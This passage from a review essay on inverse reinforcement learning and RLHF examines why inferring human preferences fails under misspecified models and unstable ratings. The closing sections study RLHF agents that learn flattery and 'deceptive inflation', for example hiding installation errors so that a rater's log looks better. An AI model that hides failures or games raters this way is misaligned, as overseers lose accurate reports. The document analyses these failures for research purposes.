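A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply p to R, so the policy's shortest program is at most slightly longer than the pair's. Using the recipes above, we can also turn a program for the policy into a program for one of the three absurd pairs by adding a few lines. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the absurd ones. The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single character, but it holds for any language that expresses these few operations briefly.

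The true pair is probably a good deal more complex, because it also specifies how far each action departs from what the person wants. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes this behaviour, but the true pair must also include how much of it is error, which people disagree about. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true pair is more complex and give arguments for this, but they do not prove it.

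They do prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely changes the length of the program. A learner that favors simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite, so simplicity is an unsafe guide even if the conjecture is false.

Changing the measure of complexity does not seem to help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows in its appendices that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest when the measure also counts running time. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the planner's favours the other two pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a mixture that applies one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest could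 still meet that requirement.

### Adding assumptions about people

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The result applies to people too, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. These normative assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, most people would assume that the woman with the alarm thinks more clearly in the evening than just after waking, which rules out the last row of the table.

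Evidence about what happens in the person's brain might replace some of these assumptions. In an example from the appendices, Alice plays poker against Bob. She holds a full house and loses only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that the odds favour her. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but calling is rational for either. Someone who could observe the procedure Alice follows might see whether she is calculating odds or assessing Bob's manner, but they would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

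The result is less damaging to existing methods than it may appear, because all of them already make a normative assumption. For example, assuming Boltzmann choice with β above zero excludes both the indifferent and the anti-rational planner. The result shows that no amount of data on behaviour can confirm such an assumption or replace it. The practical question is what happens when the assumption is roughly right but wrong in detail.

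### Misjudging actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe how IRL can go wrong when a learner misjudges what people could do, what they knew or how they planned.

If the learner treats an impossible action as available to a person, it may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it. The learner may also mistake a reflex for a chosen action. For example, it might watch a video of a pilot who reflexively hits back at an attacker. If software labels the blow as an action, the learner will treat it as evidence of the pilot's values. The learner cannot correct the label from experience, because it never observes the mental process that led to the blow.

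A learner can misread a person's preferences if it overlooks what they didn't know or forgot. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. A learner that ignores forgetting infers that someone who keeps resetting a password enjoys doing so. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a similar case, in which Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. De Font-Reaulx points out that a learner that already knows Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably picked the wrong can. This works if the learner starts with some reliable knowledge of the person's beliefs or values.

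Steinhardt and Evans use a simulation to illustrate errors about planning. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her a reward of R, minus a tiny penalty for each day's delay. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last possible day.

One Bayesian learner assumed that Alice chose optimally apart from random errors. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she then finished it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to a high rate of random error, and its estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. A second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate costs and so keep putting work off. It never assigned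 a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. Its model only had to include procrastination as a possibility.

Testing a learner's predictions may not reveal that it has misread a person's preferences. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100, a learner that infers they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that correctly infers the goal could do better, but a few small errors in its model of the plan would bring its accuracy below 99%. The difference matters when a shortcut to the goal becomes available, because the first learner predicts that the person will ignore it.

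De Font-Reaulx argues that learners confuse means with ends in this way because they record only how much people value each outcome, and not why. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a standard learner may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. De Font-Reaulx proposes modelling what she thinks the vaccination will achieve. If flu is worth −10 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccination is worth 1.5 to her. If she thinks she is immune, it is worth nothing. Such a learner could also infer values that people have never shown, such as not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. But it would need an accurate model of Miriam's beliefs, which are no easier to observe than her values.

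### How much a slightly wrong model can matter

Even a correct response model usually leaves several reward functions that predict the same behaviour, a problem researchers call partial identifiability. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. A learner with a correct Boltzmann model and unlimited data still can't detect two kinds of change to the reward function. One moves reward between earlier and later steps so that the discounted totals balance. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action without changing the average. Neither affects how the reward function ranks policies, so the learner can still recover the complete ranking. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour recovers less, because two people can agree on the best policy but rank the others differently.

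In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the response model don't change the learner's conclusion. Their learner has unlimited data and picks a reward function that reproduces the observed policy under its response model.

| Learner's model of the person | When it still identifies the best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
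|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann choice | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under conditions with no simple description | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The Boltzmann model is the most tolerant of wrong assumptions about how often people err. An assistant that thinks people name their preferred drink 80% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, will still learn which drink they prefer. But this is guaranteed only if people take their best action most often. The woman who stays in bed every morning does not, if she really wants to get up, so the guarantee fails for systematic errors like hers.

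None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay, or to a wrong account of how actions affect the environment. In 2022, Skalse and Abate required the learner to match the true ranking or the best policies exactly, but presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a similar result.

In later work, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that nothing guarantees this. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when both rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how the environment works, there is no guarantee that the learned reward function will be within a distance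 of less than 0.5 from the true one. In the worst case, the learner may do no better than picking a reward function at random.

Their explanation uses the undetectable changes described above. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. Her discount factor is 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.90. If we add 900 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the second, the changes cancel at 0.90, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. The learner therefore cannot tell the altered reward function from the original. At her true discount factor, the changes add up to 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. If the other rewards are around 1, her best route under the altered function differs from her best route under the original.

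In the example for the environment, a person moves on a slippery grid. When she tries to go right, she is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. Her reward function could give 1 for any move towards the right. It could instead give −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both functions, so she behaves the same whichever she has. On ground that is not slippery, she should go right under the first function and left under the second.

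A third theorem shows that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead a learner to infer almost the opposite of a person's preferences. This applies to Boltzmann choice and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, because people with almost opposite preferences can then behave almost identically. For example, if two people hardly care whether they drink coffee, one may choose it 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%. Excluding reward functions with small numbers does not solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel out and leave only a tiny effect on behaviour.

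These theorems concern the worst case, so one counterexample is enough to defeat a guarantee. A reward function that adds 900 at one step and removes 1,000 at the next is unlikely to describe anyone's preferences, and a learner that preferred small or sparse rewards might never choose it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the negative results, provided the true one remains in the set, but that restriction would itself be a normative assumption.

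### When better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in the learner's model of the person by the KL divergence between its predictions and the person's behaviour, which is zero when the two match, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

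Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result, which applies when actions vary continuously. For any set of demonstrations and any limit on the error in the learner's model of human behaviour, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit in every situation, but whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half its largest possible value. But the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think real biases are unlikely to do this.

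Their positive theorem requires both the person's behaviour and the learner's model to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, once an increase in a parameter has made an action less attractive, a further increase never makes it more attractive again. Under that condition:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The constant c is larger when action probabilities respond more sharply to θ, and the average covers the situations the person visits. Improving the model therefore tightens the limit on the error.

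Hong and colleagues show that, for a wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. Their result differs from Skalse and Abate's because the two groups make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which rules out the undetectable changes in the slippery grid and detour examples. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that two reward functions with nearly equal parameters can rank policies in opposite ways.

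The limit can also be too loose to help. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula gives a limit of about 7.3, but the divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that expects a random choice among the four is only 1.4.

The experiments are more encouraging than that figure. On small grids, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. In Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, they simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft or who were still learning the game. Small errors in the learner's model of the person produced small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected games from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and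 trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, its estimate of the reward improved steadily.

This is fair evidence that disasters are not typical, but the learner had to find only one number in each task. In Lunar Lander, that number was the position of the landing pad, and the learner already knew that the player wanted to land there. The final model also matched the imitated players exactly, and no designer could build a model that matches a real person exactly.

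*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared how much inference suffers from irrational behaviour and from wrong assumptions about that behaviour. When the learner had the correct model of a simulated person's bias, the bias sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped. Assuming Boltzmann choice regardless of the bias did much more damage than the biases did. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may go to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice then infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

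### Known goals and narrower aims

One way to learn a person's biases is to watch them in tasks where their goal is known. If the woman with the alarm has a plane to catch and still stays in bed, the learner has evidence that what she does in the morning is a poor guide to what she wants. It could then use that evidence on days when it does not know her plans. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

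This method still needs a normative assumption, because a planner that is sensible in the test tasks and perverse everywhere else would fit the same data. It seems reasonable to assume that people plan in much the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is less reliable when the known goals come from games and errands and the unknown ones concern health or a career.

A designer could also aim to learn less than a person's full values. Skalse and Abate note that if a machine only has to copy how an expert parks, the inferred reward need not match what the expert really wants, as long as it helps the machine imitate. But a machine that copies the expert faithfully also copies the expert's mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans add that machines often face different tasks and have different actions available than the people they learn from, so it is hard to turn a record of how people drove in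 the 1930s into a policy for a self-driving car.

Predicting behaviour in new situations is harder, but it is still not the same as learning values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many imagined situations. They would still expect a good assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they say this is not paternalism, because continuing to smoke does not prove that he values it.

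Steinhardt and Evans mention that a learner could instead try to predict the choices people would make after enough thought, expert advice or a trial of the options. A learner that could do this would not need to explain every mistake, but they say it remains difficult to turn the idea into a practical and safe algorithm. Someone would have to decide how much thought is enough and which experts to consult. These choices are also a well-defined target only if reflection leads a person to the same answer regardless of where they start.

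## Are people's preferences fixed, and do their reports reflect them?

Treating a person's answers from yesterday and today as evidence of one θ requires that their preference stayed the same. Even if the learner cannot influence people's preferences, they may change for other reasons, and the Bayesian update then goes wrong because it pools reports of different preferences as if they described the same one. To detect such a change, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again, and then work out whether a different answer reflects a new preference or a mistake.

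### Asking the same people again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people to make a moral judgement about which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, life years to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the repeats. They invited people to five sessions, up to three days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five, which took a little over eight days on average.

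For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues measured how often people departed from their own most common answer. The average was between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison, and was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Someone who answered six times at random would depart from their most common answer about 34% of the time. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, their answers on two occasions will differ 32% of the time.

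People changed their answers more often on hard comparisons, meaning those where a Bradley–Terry model of their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. The standard response model, Boltzmann choice, predicts that a person with fixed preferences will also reverse more often when the options are close, so the link with difficulty doesn't count against the assumption of fixed preferences. People also changed their answers more often if they took many features into account or thought for longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude from these results that the instability is not just random noise.

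Comparing models fitted to each session gives better evidence that preferences change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two of that person's sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, though the trend was weak (rank correlation −0.12). If preferences were fixed and errors independent, the time between sessions would not affect agreement.

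To separate real change from noise, Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on both measures.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but began by using more features. |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features and changed little. |
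| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features and changed how much weight they gave each one. |

These patterns have more than one explanation. People in the first two groups may have grown tired and ignored the details, in which case a machine should follow their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. People in the last group may have had no settled view, or may have judged each case separately. They also answered faster than the third group, so some may not have thought much about their answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over many sessions, cannot show why an individual changed, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. The study's measure of changed answers combines repeats within a session, which lasted about 22 minutes, with repeats days apart. Comparing the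 two could have narrowed the possibilities a little.

The instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. The gap was only 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model was less accurate than the individual models for every group. Noise alone could produce such gaps, since nobody can predict a random answer. But for the last group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more mistakes the further ahead they predicted, which a constant level of noise would not cause. Either these people's preferences drifted, or they answered more carelessly as the study went on.

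### Preferences that the question creates

Psychologists have proposed that people often have no preference until someone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they had given months earlier. Later researchers explained that people who have no opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

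In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but put a higher price on B. Slovic later argued that people construct preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. This would also explain why people choose differently when the same odds are described as a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

A preference reversal causes problems for a learner that assumes a single reward function. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, but scores coffee 8 out of 10 and tea 7. A learner that collects choices will infer that tea has the higher reward, and one that collects scores will infer the opposite. More data of the same kind will make each of them more confident. If a learner combines both kinds of feedback, as Jeon and colleagues propose, its conclusion will depend on how many of each it has. The designer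 could add the effect of the question format to the response model, but would first have to decide which format shows what the person really wants.

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people may not notice when someone replaces their answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes how Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. When Hall and colleagues reversed people's answers to moral questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

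In later experiments, the swaps influenced which faces people chose afterwards, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. The experimenters told people nothing new about the faces or parties, and only misled them about their own earlier answers. These results are directly relevant to whether a learner could change what people want.

Wu repeated the swap with people rating AI output. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. The workers pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose a reply explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the morning star, then praised the other reply, which wrongly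 called Lucifer a planet, for being specific and accurate.

The written justifications make this result less dramatic. Only 21% of them drew on the swapped reply, while 34.5% drew on the reply the person had originally chosen and 35.5% were too vague to tell. Many people seem to have remembered their real reasons even though they didn't object. The page also showed only one unlabeled reply, and ordinary RLHF does not swap anyone's answers. The experiment is good evidence that raters are poor at checking a record of their own choices, and that the reasons they give may not be their actual reasons. It does not test whether they would choose differently if asked again, which Wu leaves for future work.

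### How consistent are people who rate AI output?

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had rated two very similar items. Both datasets use 100-point scales. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same short chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues class 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They class another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. These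 cases show how far a rating can move, but they can't be used to estimate how often ratings change, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points.

They also compared ratings of differently worded requests that they judged to mean the same thing. In 71% of the 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by no more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. However, the comparisons come from only three pairs of requests. A rater might also see a real difference between the two reactor requests, since one asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output.

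More worryingly, the less consistent raters were also more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If errors were random and independent, removing the people who made the most of them should not move the average in one direction. But the pattern may instead come from the scale, which stops at 100, so someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

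In a small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 59% when they had originally called one reply only "slightly better". Some of the remaining cases may not be reversals, because people could also answer "about the same". The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one reply "much better".

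Other studies find people much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two replies were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that nine people who scored 300 AI replies agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967. That correlation measures agreement between people, not one person's stability over time, but the scores could not have matched so closely if each person's had been mostly random.

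The kind of question asked may explain much of the difference. Judging similarity doesn't require a preference, and people can agree on which replies are good when quality varies widely. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks are like this and that the answers probably reflect stable preferences. The assumption that preferences are stable is weakest for close calls and questions about values, where a designer is also least able to write down the right answer without asking people.

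### What people compare when they compare behaviours

A consistent answer can still mean something different from what the learner assumes. RLHF usually assumes that people who compare two clips of behaviour respond to partial return, the total reward earned within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results:

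regret(clip) = V(start) − [total reward in clip + V(end)]

V is the most reward anyone could still earn from a given situation. The model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret in place of reward.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. But the robot will have to undo the steps away from the goal, so that clip has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret of 0. The regret model predicts that people will choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

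To test the two models against a known reward function, Knox and colleagues taught 50 online workers to steer a delivery van around a grid where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and moving cost money. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, which gave 1,812 preferences in all. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. This is clear evidence that partial return leaves out something that influences people's preferences, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

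The partial-return model can also miss what matters most about a task. If both clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the predicted preference stays the same. The model therefore cannot distinguish a robot that loses 1 point per step, and should hurry to the goal, from one that gains 1 point per step and should never reach it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer according to regret but the learner assumes they answered according to partial return. In the example above, the learner could explain the answers by giving each step towards the goal a reward of 0 and each step away −2. A robot that maximised those rewards would still walk to the goal. But the rewards reflect how good each step was on that particular map, so if someone moved the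 goal, the robot would go to the old location.

The way researchers ask a question also affects which quantity people base their answers on. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the reward function the same and changed only the wording of the question. In some settings, this brought people's answers significantly closer to a chosen preference model, as did training people to follow that model. They compare human feedback to survey answers, and cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgment because they thought their answers would shape a learning system.

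People may also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no such position bias in people comparing two AI replies. People who reread the replies agreed with each other more, while those who went back and forth between them agreed less.

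The evidence on length is less direct. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF and found a correlation of 0.16 between the length of a reply and its score. When Wu randomly swapped 30% of the training labels, the correlation rose to 0.29. Random swaps don't change what people prefer, so the increase came from how the reward models learned. If a reward model gives longer replies higher scores, that is therefore only weak evidence that the people who labelled its training data preferred them.

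### Can a richer fixed preference absorb the change?

A single preference about how the whole day should go explains why someone wants coffee in the morning and tea at night, without any change of mind. People who defend the assumption that preferences are fixed can explain many apparent changes in the same way.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) develops a way to infer the preferences of people who are still learning how the world works. Suppose a person has two buttons, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but doesn't know which is which. Her first press gives no evidence of what she wants. If she gets a banana and then switches buttons, she probably wants an apple. She switched because she learned something about the buttons, not because her preference changed.

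In a test with simulated people on a small grid, an observer had to infer each person's reward function from 25 equally likely candidates. When the person was still learning but the observer assumed their behaviour was settled, the observer gave the true reward function barely more than its initial 4% probability after 181 demonstrations. An observer that allowed for learning did well in most cases, even if it was wrong about the details of how the person learned.

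This defence can be tested, because it predicts that people will change their behaviour after informative results and that their choices will eventually stabilise. It doesn't fit the kidney study very well. Participants never found out what happened to the patients, so they could only have been learning about their own values, and many of them did not reach stable choices.

If a preference may depend on anything, even the day or the wording of the question, the claim that preferences are fixed can explain any behaviour, as Mindermann and Armstrong's fully rational planner could. If someone favours patient A on Monday, B on Wednesday and A on Friday, they may have a fixed preference for exactly that sequence. A comparison that appears six times has 64 possible patterns of answers, and some fixed preference fits each of them. The claim then rules nothing out, and past answers give no guidance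 about the next one. Acting on such a preference can also do harm, as in *Heroin model*.

To make predictions again, the defender has to limit what a preference may depend on. It seems reasonable for a choice of drink to depend on the time of day, but not for a choice between kidney patients to depend on which side of the screen each appears on. With such limits, the claim can fail. If people's answers changed with the patients' positions, the defender would have to call that an error. But the defender cannot work out where to set these limits from people's choices alone.

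### Can a false model predict well enough?

A defender could instead admit that the model is not literally true but argue that it works. The delivery experiment gives this view some support. When Knox and colleagues trained on about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving, even though the partial-return model was wrong about how people judged the clips. However, the partial-return model did worse than random driving without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected solely to improve its performance.

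Random labeling errors do limited damage to a reward model. Wu found that swapping 10% of the training labels at random reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5. Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the reward model lost almost all of its signal. This test overstates the problem, since people who are unsure about close pairs would still label about half of them correctly, but it shows that a modest error rate can do serious damage if the errors don't cancel out.

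The cost of this defence is that good predictions say little about what the answers mean. Imagine that 100 people each compare A and B once, and 75 choose A. Bradley–Terry fits this with a reward difference of 1.10, and will correctly predict how another 100 similar people vote. But at least three different situations would produce the same result:

| What the 100 people are like | Share who would give the same answer if asked again |
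|---|---|
| All lean towards A and would choose it 75% of the time | 62.5% |
| 75 firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B | 100% |
| 50 firmly prefer A and 50 have no preference and answer at random | 75% |

A designer would want to respond differently to each of the three situations. A system that always gives people A fails a quarter of them in the second situation but nobody in the third. Asking the same people the same questions again would distinguish the three, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely include repeated items. They suggest that repeating even a small share of the questions would help.

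They also consider the reply that a more detailed noise model could handle all this. They reject it because a missing preference, a constructed one and a misread question each call for different treatment. This seems too strong, because a response model can represent a missing preference by setting β to zero for that question, and can include a separate term for the effect of wording. But nobody can estimate these quantities from one answer per person.

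Repeating a question does not show whether raters interpret it the same way. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer consistently and still disagree with the other. To find out why, someone would have to ask them what they thought the question meant.

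## What happens when a trained system can influence the people who rate it?

In RLHF, the system that learns from people's ratings also writes the replies they rate, so it can lead them to make mistakes. Christiano argued that a Bayesian learner has no reason to push people towards a favoured answer if its model treats preferences as fixed. RLHF does not train that kind of learner, so his argument gives little reassurance here.

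A Bayesian learner whose model included the fact that flattery raises every score would discount the scores of its flattering replies. The reinforcement learning algorithm has no step that does this. It makes higher-scoring replies more likely and computes no probabilities over preferences, so conservation of expected evidence does not apply to it.

Taylor's two-model machine, which used one model to predict reports and another to interpret them, is the closest match to RLHF from the 2016 debate. RLHF finds which replies score well by trial and error instead of using a predictive model, and its algorithm treats every score as accurate. The system doesn't have to predict how anyone will react, so it can acquire a manipulative habit without intent, because manipulative replies scored well.

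Even a slight bias among raters can produce a strong habit. RLHF usually penalises a policy for moving away from the model it started from. If λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty and r(y) the reward for reply y, the best policy is:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y) / λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one

Suppose raters comparing two equally good replies choose the more agreeable one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a reward difference of 0.20. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by about 7.4, so a model that gave agreeable replies 20% of the time before training will give them 65% of the time afterward.

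If the reward model stays frozen during training, the policy cannot change raters' minds, but it can learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates. Because the reward model was trained on human ratings, those replies may also mislead people who read them later. When developers collect new ratings during training, or train on users' feedback, the policy also influences the evidence it learns from.

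### Raters who see only part of what happened

RLHF usually assumes that raters know everything relevant about the behaviour they compare. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when they do not. For example, a user may see an assistant's answer but not the web pages the assistant read. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about what happened and makes a Boltzmann choice based on the total reward she expects under that belief. The learner treats her choices as judgments of what actually happened, so it learns how good each course of events looks to her.

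In one of their examples, an agent has to install software called CUDA, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used that command. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either skipped the installation or hid a failure.

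Suppose success is worth 10, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because nobody will know to fix it. In the first case, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a blank log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely, so she values the log at −3. In the second case, the installation works only 10% of the time, and she thinks a blank log is 90% likely to mean a hidden failure, so she values it at −5.4.

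| Agent's choice | First case: true value | First case: value to the rater | Second case: true value | Second case: value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 3.5 | −4.4 | −3.9 |

In the first case, the agent should show errors, but RLHF teaches it to hide them unless the rater thinks a blank log is at least 83% likely to mean a hidden failure. In the second case, the agent should skip the installation, but RLHF teaches it to make an attempt that will probably fail, because skipping looks suspicious. Simulations by Lang and colleagues produced the same two choices.

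Lang and colleagues describe two faults a policy can have compared with the policy that is actually best. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to raters and leads them to overestimate it more. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it, like a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next step. They prove that a policy that looks best to raters but isn't must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that events fully determine what raters see.

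A learner could instead use a correct model of what raters see and believe. In four simulated cases, this led to the best policy three times, whereas ordinary RLHF never did. The approach failed in the case where the agent hides errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether errors are hidden or shown, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a reward function that gives 20 to success with errors hidden and 0 to success with errors shown fits her answers as well as one that gives 10 to both. No amount of feedback would rule out the first function, and an agent that adopted it would hide errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case also left the reward undetermined.

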